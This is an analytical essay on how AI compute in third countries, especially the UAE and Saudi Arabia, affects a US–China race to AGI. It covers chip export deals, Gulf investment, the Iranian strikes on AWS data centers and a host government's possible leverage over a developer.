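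H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. They ignore memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a model handles long tasks for many users. Epoch AI has built a separate index for that kind of work, and by that index the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the new index but only 50% of peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). H100-equivalents therefore understate how well equipped a country is to run AI systems if it has just bought Blackwell chips, and overstate it if the country can't buy them. The index is a theoretical estimate, though, and when Epoch checked it on one model, a leading Blackwell system handled about half the predicted load.

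### The share the race leaves out

In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the leading American project has 15–20% of the world's compute and the Chinese national project has 10%, a lead of 5–10 percentage points. The compute in third countries is 10% of the world total, at least as large as this lead, but it has no role in the plot.

If all of the 10% went to China, the Chinese project would have 20% and would catch or overtake the leader. If it went to the leading American company instead, the lead would grow to 15–20 percentage points. Nobody expects a transfer on that scale, but China would need only half of the 10% to erase the lead at the low end of its range, or a quarter of the 20% that the August 2027 chapter leaves unassigned.

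In newer figures, third countries host nearly twice as much compute as China. OpenAI was probably the largest user among the American laboratories at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it used 10–15% of the compute then in operation, slightly less than the share the AI Futures Project expects a leader to have in 2026–2027. Google's AI laboratory probably used slightly less than half of the compute its parent company owned. If Google gave the laboratory all of its compute, the laboratory would have a quarter of the world's total, nearly as much as China and all third countries combined.

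Third countries also do very little frontier training with the compute they host. Poleg's chart of Epoch's database of notable AI models shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models. This is good evidence that the race has two players today, but it doesn't show what the remaining compute could do if its hosts or owners chose differently.

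### How much could third countries really use?

One objection is that no single country controls the omitted share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. ABP Live, a Hindi-language news site, puts India's share at 1.6%.

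The plans for 2031 are no more concentrated. Europe 2031 forecasts a world total of about 370 gigawatts. The UAE and India have each announced 5 gigawatts of large projects, a little over 1% of that total, and France would have about 2%. OpenAI's internal forecast for its own capacity in 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, more than any of these three countries would have in 2031 from the projects announced so far.

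Pooling would help, but much of the compute would not reach the shared project. The AI Futures Project assumes that China, with a single government and a strong motive, gets two-thirds of its compute into one project. If third countries pooled the same share of their 10%, their project would have less than 7%. This would still exceed the low end of the American lead, but dozens of governments would probably pool a much smaller share than a single government would.

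Some of the compute also belongs to American companies. Epoch AI publishes owners and locations separately, so the size of the overlap is uncertain, but a minimum can be calculated. The five large American companies own 71% of the world's compute, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about another 3% at its two sites in Memphis. That makes 74%, but only 72% of the world's compute is in the United States, so at least 2% must be American-owned compute abroad. The real figure is higher, because this calculation assumes that the six companies own all the compute in the United States. For each 1% of the world's compute that other owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, keep in the United States, another 1% owned by the six companies must be abroad.

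If those other owners have 5–8%, which is a guess, the six companies own compute in third countries equal to 7–10% of the world total. About half of the 18% located there would be American, and non-American owners would have the remaining 8–11%, still about as much as the lead. The published data can't rule out a much smaller non-American share, because an error of a few points in either dataset would change the result considerably, and the location figures are from six months later than the ownership figures.

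Chinese companies already use part of the remaining compute. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute, much of it in Southeast Asia. Rented clusters provide roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China could use to train its most advanced models, about as much compute as Anthropic used for all purposes at the end of 2025. This is about a third of the compute available to China for such training. Counting compute by owner therefore does not show how much China already depends on third countries.

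American ownership weakens the case that third countries could build a rival project, but it doesn't stop a host from switching off a data center. To erase the American lead by switching data centers off, hosts would need between a third and a half of the leading project's compute on their territory. They probably have far less than that now, since the five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States.

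## The UAE and Saudi data-center agreements

Abu Dhabi has announced a data-center campus that would be the largest outside the United States, and Saudi Arabia hopes to have more capacity than that by 2034. Both plans rely on American chips. The United States dropped the Biden administration's caps on chip exports in 2025 and then began negotiating with one government at a time.

### The January 2025 rule

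The caps were part of the AI diffusion framework, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office. The framework sorted countries into three groups. Close American allies would face few restrictions. For countries such as China, officials would refuse licences by default, even if the buyer was a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would get a quota.

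The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) put the default quota at 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Buyers could also get chips outside the quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) mentions new licence exceptions and an updated scheme for approving trusted data centers.

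Companies never had to comply with the framework's requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before they were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework. This only began the rescission. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that a formal notice and a replacement rule were still to come, and that officials gave no timetable for the replacement.

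Exporters still needed American licences to send advanced chips to the Gulf. With a quota, Gulf governments could have planned around a fixed number of chips. Case-by-case licensing can give them far more, but Washington can ask for something in return for each licence.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump toured the Gulf in the week of the rescission. On 15 May he and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names the Emirati company G42 as the builder, with several American companies helping to operate the site. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, formed G42 in 2018, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026). He also chairs the government's council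 on AI, so G42, though private, has close ties to the state.

The two governments presented the campus as a regional service center from which American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres. Being close to users reduces delay when running models but hardly matters for training them, although the same chips could do either job.

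The compute is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, in which a buyer passes chips to someone who isn't allowed to have them. The two governments also agreed to tighten know-your-customer checks, which require operators to find out who is really renting their machines. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project in the United States.

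Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it using Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The companies planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Capacity Media's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* reports that they gave no date for the full gigawatt.

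*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) points out that people often confuse the cluster with the campus. This confusion makes the published costs hard to interpret. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister put the cost at more than $30 billion. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reports this as the price of a 5-gigawatt project, which would be about $6 billion per gigawatt. Alexander puts the usual cost at $10–20 billion or more per gigawatt, so $30 billion would pay for one to three gigawatts. The minister's figure may therefore cover only the first gigawatt or two, or the buildings without most of the chips.

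### The reported chip allowance

Under a preliminary deal reported by Silicon UK, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year starting in 2025. G42 would get 20% of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest.

If the yearly allowance consisted entirely of GB300-class chips, each doing about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, it would equal about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The world added roughly 13 million in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates, so the UAE would have received a little over 9% of that year's new compute. G42's own share would have been about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is just under 2% of the new compute but five times the default quota in the diffusion framework.

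Silicon UK also reports that the framework would have given the UAE a quarter to a third as much computing power as the new deal. The default quota was far smaller than that, so the comparison presumably includes chips the UAE could have imported under the framework's other provisions.

The full allowance of 500,000 chips a year would fill the 5-gigawatt campus in about five years. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips uses about 140 kilowatts, or just under 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a year's imports would need a little less than a gigawatt, and the whole campus would hold about 2.6 million chips.

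The UAE has to build power stations on a similar scale. Its data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average load of about 340 megawatts. Running at full load, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate would increase that by more than half. The whole campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the entire country does now. The National lists two large projects that would help. One combines solar panels and batteries to supply a constant gigawatt from 2027, and the other is a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centers. Even if both projects supplied only the campus, they would meet less than half of its demand.

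State-backed companies in the UAE plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, whereas an American developer can wait years for a grid connection. The National considers this coordination harder to copy than the cheap energy. The coordination is an advantage if the race is short, because electricity is increasingly what delays new data centers. However, The National notes that companies in the UAE can't sign their own contracts for renewable power, which may deter American operators with clean-energy commitments.

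### Humain and the Saudi partnership

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 as a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain builds data centers, sells cloud computing and develops the Arabic language model ALLaM. Aramco, the state oil company, is taking a 49% stake, and the PIF will keep 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

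Humain's first chip order was much smaller than its longer-term plans with Nvidia. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain* reports that Nvidia was to ship it 18,000 GB300 chips. The two companies were also planning up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, which TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* equates to several hundred thousand chips. TrendForce estimates that 18,000 chips would use about 35 megawatts, or 7% of the planned maximum.

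The agreements between the two governments took longer. Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* says that American policy on Gulf exports "dragged on for longer than many expected". The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. It covers advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment, according to a State Department summary quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025).

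The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit describes an AI memorandum that gives Saudi Arabia access to leading American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. It mentions no quantity of chips, so the public terms are vaguer than those for Abu Dhabi, where the US and UAE governments named a site, a capacity and a class of permitted users.

Companies announced most of the specific projects. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a data center with AMD and Cisco that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to 1 gigawatt, a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia, a 2-gigawatt cluster with the American start-up Luma AI, and a partnership with Elon Musk's xAI. The first three total 3.5 gigawatts at full size, but Humain aims for only 3 gigawatts across its whole program by 2030, so some of these projects must overlap or come after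 2030.

EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain expanded its plans again in October 2026 and now wants 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Humain also expanded its work with Nvidia to as much as 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. At Oxagon, a planned industrial city on the Red Sea, contractors are building the first 100 megawatts of a site that Humain is developing with DataVolt, the data-center company that will own and operate it. Nebius, a European cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that capacity, starting in the last quarter of 2027.

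The 2027 target looks very ambitious next to these projects. The Nvidia expansion, the first part of Oxagon and the first part of the AMD project total 284 megawatts if none of them overlap, which is a sixth of 1.7 gigawatts. Humain has other plans that could fill some of the gap, but a company that breaks ground in September 2026 will find it hard to have a site running by the end of 2027.

### From announcement to operation

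After a company announces a project's capacity, the US government must license the chips, the supplier must ship them, and the operator must connect them in a building with power and cooling before the project adds any compute. Reports often quote the announced capacity as if it already existed, but in the Gulf far less has been licensed, shipped or connected than announced.

On 19 November 2025, the US government licensed chip sales to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. For G42, this was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary deal, under which imports were supposed to start in 2025.

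Together, the two licences cover 70,000 chips, or about 175,000 H100-equivalents, which is a little over 1% of the compute the world added in 2025. Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, estimates that the Gulf could account for 5–10% of new AI chips over the next decade. Imports would have to grow several times over relative to the world total to reach even the low end of that range. However, the two licences exclude chips that American operators import for themselves, which would make up four-fifths of the UAE's chips under the preliminary deal.

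A licence for 35,000 chips would cover about 68 megawatts of computing capacity, a third of the first phase of Stargate UAE. If G42 puts all of its chips there, the chips for the other two-thirds must come from American operators or further licences.

Humain may also need more licences, because its order could exceed the November 2025 licence's limit of 35,000 Blackwell equivalents. It plans to install about 6,000 Blackwell chips in late 2026 and about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips from mid-2027. That is about 27,000 chips in total, but each Rubin chip counts as more than one Blackwell equivalent because it is considerably faster.

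Some chips have been delivered to Saudi Arabia and are running. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported at the end of August that the AMD systems were in operation. TelecomTV says they serve customers inside and outside the kingdom, and that Humain had launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 systems for Saudi government agencies and companies. It does not give the number of chips or their capacity in megawatts, but the systems running in August may well have been small, since the next batch of B300s, due in the last quarter of 2026, needs only 14 megawatts.

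The evidence from Abu Dhabi is less clear. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* still reported that the first phase of the campus was expected to open before the end of the year. An executive at a state-owned AI company said that work had never stopped during the war with Iran, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, from October, describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. Late that month, The National reported that it was unclear how far the work had progressed. The executive has an obvious reason to sound confident, but the two accounts are compatible, because the building may be nearly complete while the installation of the chips, which outsiders can't easily see, has much further to go.

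| Date | Project | Stage | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | G42 | Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | US Department of Commerce |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain | Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | US Department of Commerce |
| August 2026 | Humain, AMD systems | Delivered and running | No figure given | TelecomTV |
| Around August 2026 | Humain, Nvidia B300 cloud | Delivered and running | No figure given | TelecomTV |
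| October 2026 | Stargate UAE, first phase | Almost finished | 200 MW | El Colombiano |
| Last quarter of 2026 | Humain, more B300s | Planned | 14 MW, about 6,000 chips | EnterpriseAM |
| From mid-2027 | Humain, Vera Rubin | Planned | 70 MW, about 21,000 chips | EnterpriseAM |
| From the last quarter of 2027 | Oxagon | Under construction | 100 MW | EnterpriseAM |

Beyond Stargate's first gigawatt, the Abu Dhabi campus is still only a plan. After Iranian strikes on data centers in the region, the UAE began reworking that plan into a network of smaller sites with underground facilities and air defenses. Each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, which would raise the cost. Large training runs also work best when the chips are close together, so a dispersed campus would probably be better suited to serving customers than to training a frontier model.

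Several terms that matter for control over the compute are not public. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't describe them. Outsiders can't tell from it whether American inspectors may visit the sites, how the companies must screen foreign customers, or what happens if a company breaks the rules.

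*Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that Humain has also reserved 50 of its 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips for an American customer it has not named. If the customer is a frontier developer, Saudi Arabia will host some of the computing used in the race to AGI. The reservation would matter much less if the customer is a software company serving users in the region.

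### Gulf money in American AI

The UAE and Saudi Arabia also finance data centers in the United States, partly as a condition of getting chips. Middle East AI News describes a White House policy of pairing looser export controls with investment in America. The UAE's ambassador made the same connection when he welcomed G42's licence. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists Emirati investments in American data centers, energy systems and chip factories as part of a long-term strategy.

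Most of the Emirati money comes through MGX, an investment company that G42 formed with Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. MGX is aiming for a portfolio of $100 billion. It was one of the four initial equity funders of the American Stargate project, with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Stargate's headline figure is $500 billion over four years. Alexander puts MGX's pledges to American data centers only at "tens of billions of dollars".

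In October 2025, MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority joined a consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers, one of the largest American operators, at a valuation of $40 billion. The Gulf investors put up only part of that sum. Aligned has 5 gigawatts of capacity, as much as the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

Another Abu Dhabi fund, ADQ, plans to invest up to $12.5 billion in power supplies for American data centers through a partnership with Energy Capital Partners. Damac, a private Dubai developer with long-standing ties to the Trump Organization, has committed at least $20 billion to build 2 gigawatts of data centers in the United States over four years. Damac's money doesn't come from a sovereign wealth fund, though some accounts count it as Gulf state investment.

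Gulf funds also buy shares in AI developers. MGX, for example, was one of the investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024.

Saudi Arabia has promised the largest sum but given the least detail about how it will be spent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced in May 2025 that Saudi Arabia had committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, and in November the crown prince raised this to almost $1 trillion. The money is for American infrastructure, technology and industry in general, and the White House gives no separate amount for AI. It is also hard to believe that Saudi Arabia could invest this much quickly. According to Alexander, all six Gulf monarchies together sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, so $1 trillion would equal more than three years of their combined outflow at that rate.

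The PIF has expensive commitments at home too. Arab News reports that Humain's $667 million financing deal is for about 25 megawatts of chips. At the same cost per megawatt, the 1.7 gigawatts Humain wants in 2027 would cost about $45 billion. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants the company to rely less on its shareholders for money, and it is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data-center fund. Humain plans to sign up customers before it builds and use their contracts to attract lenders, so the pace of construction depends on foreign demand as well as Saudi wealth.

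The war has made both governments' finances harder to predict. Before it began, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE to run budget surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years. Alexander expects the Fund to revise its forecasts for the region, but he notes that lasting high oil prices could leave some Gulf governments better off. Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion, and dividends from those holdings would let them keep investing in AI even if government budgets weakened.

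## What compute in the Gulf does to a two-player race

American companies will use most of the chips in Abu Dhabi, and Gulf funds are helping to pay for data centers in the United States. These ties are a reason to count the Gulf's compute on the American side and keep the race at two players. Whether that is right depends on how much compute the Gulf will have and who could take it away.

### The Abu Dhabi campus on the scale of *AI 2027*

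In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the world's AI data centers need 38 gigawatts at peak at the end of 2026, and OpenBrain needs 6. China's central site in the scenario has 4 gigawatts in August 2027. The table compares Abu Dhabi's plans with these figures and with Colossus 2 in Memphis. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts in June 2026 and was the largest site Epoch AI had observed. The percentages are simple arithmetic, not published estimates.

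| Compared with | Whole campus (5 GW, planned) | First phase of Stargate UAE (200 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, 2026 (6 GW) | 83% | 3% |
| World AI power in the scenario, 2026 (38 GW) | 13% | 0.5% |
| China's central site, August 2027 (4 GW) | 125% | 5% |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 (0.946 GW) | 529% | 21% |

The middle column compares the UAE's planned campus, which has no completion date, with a scenario's figures for 2026 and 2027. This makes the UAE look like a third contender in the race, with a bigger site than China's, but 5 gigawatts may be little more than 1% of the world total by the time American suppliers have filled the campus with chips.

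The capacity already running is much smaller. *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release on IT Business Net dated 17 November 2026, still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". Even if every data center in the UAE had been running AI in 2025, their average load of about 340 megawatts would have been less than 6% of OpenBrain's power and under 1% of the scenario's world total.

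The scenario's figure for American AI capacity may be a little high. It assumes 33 gigawatts in 2026, while Goldman Sachs forecasts imply about 59 gigawatts of American data-center capacity of every kind at the end of that year, so AI would have to account for more than half. A lower American figure would make the Gulf's share larger, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

### The case that Gulf sites help the United States

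Supporters usually start with energy. The National reports that projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for an American grid connection. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a working paper from the RAND think tank (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), reports that the United States has added only about 1 gigawatt of net generating capacity a year since 2010, compared with 50 in China. It also notes that China built a 1,287-mile power line in under three years, while a 732-mile American line took more than fifteen years to get from proposal to groundbreaking.

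Their example of what Gulf governments can do, the futuristic Saudi city of Neom, is less encouraging. The state has kept funding it while the cost rose to $1 trillion and the plans shrank. Neom demonstrates a willingness to spend despite market signals, but an AI developer needs data centers that actually get finished.

American data centers are also growing quickly despite grid constraints. Goldman Sachs counts 36.3 gigawatts of new capacity scheduled for 2027. At that rate, the whole Abu Dhabi campus equals about seven weeks of American construction, and its first 200 megawatts equal about two days. Builders often miss such schedules, but even at half the pace, the campus would equal only about three months of construction.

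The energy argument depends on whether chips or power run out first. If American companies have more chips than they can power at home, each gigawatt in the Gulf adds to the compute on their side. If chips are scarcer, Gulf power adds nothing to the total and only affects where the chips go. The National identifies power as the bottleneck, while CNAS identifies chips. The rising American share of new compute fits the CNAS view better, since companies short of power at home should have been sending more chips abroad. This is weak evidence, however, because slow export licensing would also have kept chips in the US.

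Gulf capital matters more to some American companies than to others. Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to Bilal Baloch, writing for the Atlantic Council (2026). Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, so the biggest cloud companies could manage without Gulf money. AI developers that rent their chips and depend on investors have fewer alternatives. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, mentions reports that funds in the region may join a financing round of $20–30 billion. Gulf funds could make these investments without chips being located in the Gulf, but chips are much of what Gulf governments want in return.

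There is also a diplomatic argument that Gulf governments will build data centers anyway, and that Huawei will equip them if Nvidia doesn't. Huawei announced a $400 million investment in Saudi cloud services in 2023, and the Emirati telecoms company e& works with both Huawei and Microsoft. But China has few chips to spare. If filled with GB300s, the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 6.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. Less efficient Chinese hardware would provide about 2.6 million on the same power, still nearly China's entire stock. China could supply a few small sites now and perhaps large ones in the 2030s. Keeping Huawei out therefore matters more for long-term influence than for a race that ends in 2028.

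### The case that they weaken it

The most familiar worry is that chips will end up in China. Smugglers have probably moved some through both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but the amounts licensed so far are too small to matter much. If all 35,000 chips that G42 is allowed to buy reached China, they would add about 3% to China's compute, while a full year's imports under the preliminary deal would add about 45%. Moving that many chips unnoticed would be hard, because they come in large servers that each draw as much power as a small factory. Renting them to a Chinese company through a front company would be easier, and inspectors couldn't detect it by counting the machines.

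Model weights are much easier to move than chips. A developer has to put a copy of its model in Abu Dhabi to run it there, and the Chinese spies in *AI 2027* need less than two hours to copy a model's weights. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, told a conference in November that protection has to cover substations, cable routes and "every vendor with remote access", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). A developer can encrypt the stored weights, or keep its best models at home as OpenBrain does in that scenario. But a site that never runs the best models can't contribute much to automated AI research, so making a Gulf site more useful in the race also means exposing better models to theft.

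Kalra and colleagues worry that countries with better power supplies could draw American training and research abroad. There is little sign of this at the frontier. The sites that Epoch AI expects to hold the record for size until March 2028 are all in the United States, and the largest, which Amazon is building for Anthropic in Indiana, should reach 1.9 gigawatts. If chips are scarce, though, those installed in Abu Dhabi are unavailable to sites that the American government can protect and regulate directly.

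A host could also exploit its position by seizing the machines, taxing them or threatening to do either. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI замразява мегасделка за дата център в Абу Даби* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a gigawatt of capacity can require at least $50 billion of servers and infrastructure. A company that has spent this much can't easily leave, so the host's bargaining position improves once the site is running. But seizing one customer's machines would frighten off the others, and the UAE wants more chips and more tenants. Al Kuwaiti says the country aims to be the world's "most trusted digital hub".

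### Could the Gulf change sides?

Baloch's Atlantic Council article defends Gulf dealings with both American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers as non-alignment, in the tradition of Nehru's India during the Cold War. He argues that the chokepoint in frontier AI is legal, because the government with authority over the company that owns a model controls the model wherever it runs, and that countries need their own capital to work around this. Baloch is a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital firm, so he has a stake in the argument, but he concedes its main weakness, that the Gulf still has to buy chips and frontier models from the US and China.

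Washington used that weakness as leverage in its chip deal with the UAE, but it is unclear how completely Abu Dhabi has cut its AI ties with China. G42 gave up its Chinese investments, but they went to Lunate, a fund that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. Saudi funds have kept investing in Chinese AI. Both governments seem to be backing the side they expect to win, and might reconsider if the United States fell behind.

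Today's 35,000 chips are too few to help either side noticeably, but a full campus could more than triple China's compute if Chinese companies could use it. The United States is supplying the hardware that could turn the UAE into a swing state, so it can decide how far that process goes.

### The strikes of March 2026

Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf before any of them could play much part in the race. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

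AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from putting out fires. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a single accident shouldn't stop them all. Two of the three Emirati zones failed. The third kept working but was strained by extra traffic, Halverson reports in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*. Kahn (2026) writes that the outages affected banks and payment services but caused little trouble outside the region. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

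Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site too, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region is effectively offline. Most customers had used backups to move elsewhere, but others lost their data permanently, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

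Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops (The Straits Times). Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), a partisan Iranian account, argues that the UAE made its own projects targets by hosting American troops. In October, a former Guard commander warned that AI facilities across the region could be hit if the fighting resumed.

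Emirati officials are redesigning the campus and considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The Straits Times says the first phase will probably go ahead with some added protection. Fakti.bg expects insurance and financing for such projects to cost more, but doesn't estimate how much more.

Tenants have become more cautious. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which also relays Wall Street Journal reporting, said in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the 20% of the campus it was expected to take. But OpenAI hasn't left, and according to Lee, it had signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services by early November. Amazon and Microsoft are continuing their plans in Saudi Arabia.

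### An attacker from outside the race

*AI 2027* came out a month before the UAE announced its campus, so it could hardly have included it. The more important gap is that the only threat of military attack in the story is between Washington and Beijing. Iran isn't competing to build AGI, and neither explanation for the strikes has anything to do with which country is ahead, so a two-player scenario leaves out this kind of attacker.

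The strikes probably had no effect on the race, because the damaged sites served ordinary cloud customers. An attack on a site that a frontier developer relied on could matter much more, mainly because repairs take so long. Six months after the strikes, AWS still had no date for restoring service. In *AI 2027*, a data center that went down for that long in March 2027 could be offline for almost the whole takeoff.

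Attacks like these are also harder to deter than the ones in the scenario. A Chinese missile strike on a data center in Indiana would risk a world war. Iran was already at war when it hit the AWS sites, so it had less to lose. A superpower that wanted its rival's foreign data centers destroyed might find a country like Iran useful.

### A host government asks for the model

Suppose Stargate UAE has reached its full gigawatt by 2028, and an American developer with 6 gigawatts in total is using it while AI systems take over the developer's research. The Emirati government asks for the same access to the newest model that the White House has, and hints that the site's electricity may otherwise become unreliable. No Gulf government has made such a threat, but cutting the power is feasible. On the day of the first strikes, Emirati authorities cut power to a cluster of Amazon data centers because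 of a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

The delay a host country could cause by switching off a developer's compute can be roughly estimated. Let *T* be the months of research left at full speed, *H* the compute the host can switch off and *R* the developer's compute elsewhere. If research speed is proportional to compute and the power stays off, the delay is *T* × *H*/*R*. With six months left, losing 1 gigawatt out of 6 would delay the developer by about five weeks, and losing only the first 200 megawatts would delay it by six days. If the developer had the finished 5-gigawatt campus in addition to 6 gigawatts elsewhere, losing the campus would delay it by five months.

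*AI 2027* puts China three to six months behind the US, so only the threat to the whole campus could change who comes first. Even the delay estimated for that threat is probably too high, because the developer could move chips from paying customers to research.

The United States could retaliate within minutes by having the developer cut off Emirati users and erase the weights stored at the site. This would protect the model but wouldn't restore the power. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, calls the home country's power to withdraw a system a kill switch. She also describes a "soft kill switch", which slows a model down, makes it less accurate or replaces it with an older version, so that the customer can't prove anything has happened. The developer would probably have to cooperate. Baloch reports that American export controls led Anthropic to disable its two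 most capable models worldwide in mid-2026.

Moving the work to other data centers might take hours or days if they had spare capacity. AWS customers moved their work after the strikes, but during a takeoff the developer's other chips would presumably already be in use.

Washington could also stop chip exports almost at once. The National reports that the UAE can import advanced American chips without individual licences only until about April 2027, so it will need American consent again before this hypothetical dispute begins. But an export ban would leave installed chips running, so it would hurt the UAE badly over two years but hardly at all in a six-month takeoff.

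The strongest American threat is to withdraw military protection from the UAE. The president could make it in a single phone call, and the UAE would have to take it seriously because Iran is just across the Gulf. But carrying it out would be awkward, because the United States uses an air base there and its companies' chips would be exposed to Iranian missiles. American troops could perhaps seize the data center within hours, but they would also need the power stations and transmission lines that supply it, and the Emirati engineers who run them.

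A deal seems more likely than any of this, because the demand is easy to meet. The White House could offer Abu Dhabi the kind of limited access that the Five Eyes get in *AI 2027*, without handing over the weights. Even that would change the scenario, because the Emirati government could find out what OpenBrain has built months before the October leak and decide whom to tell.

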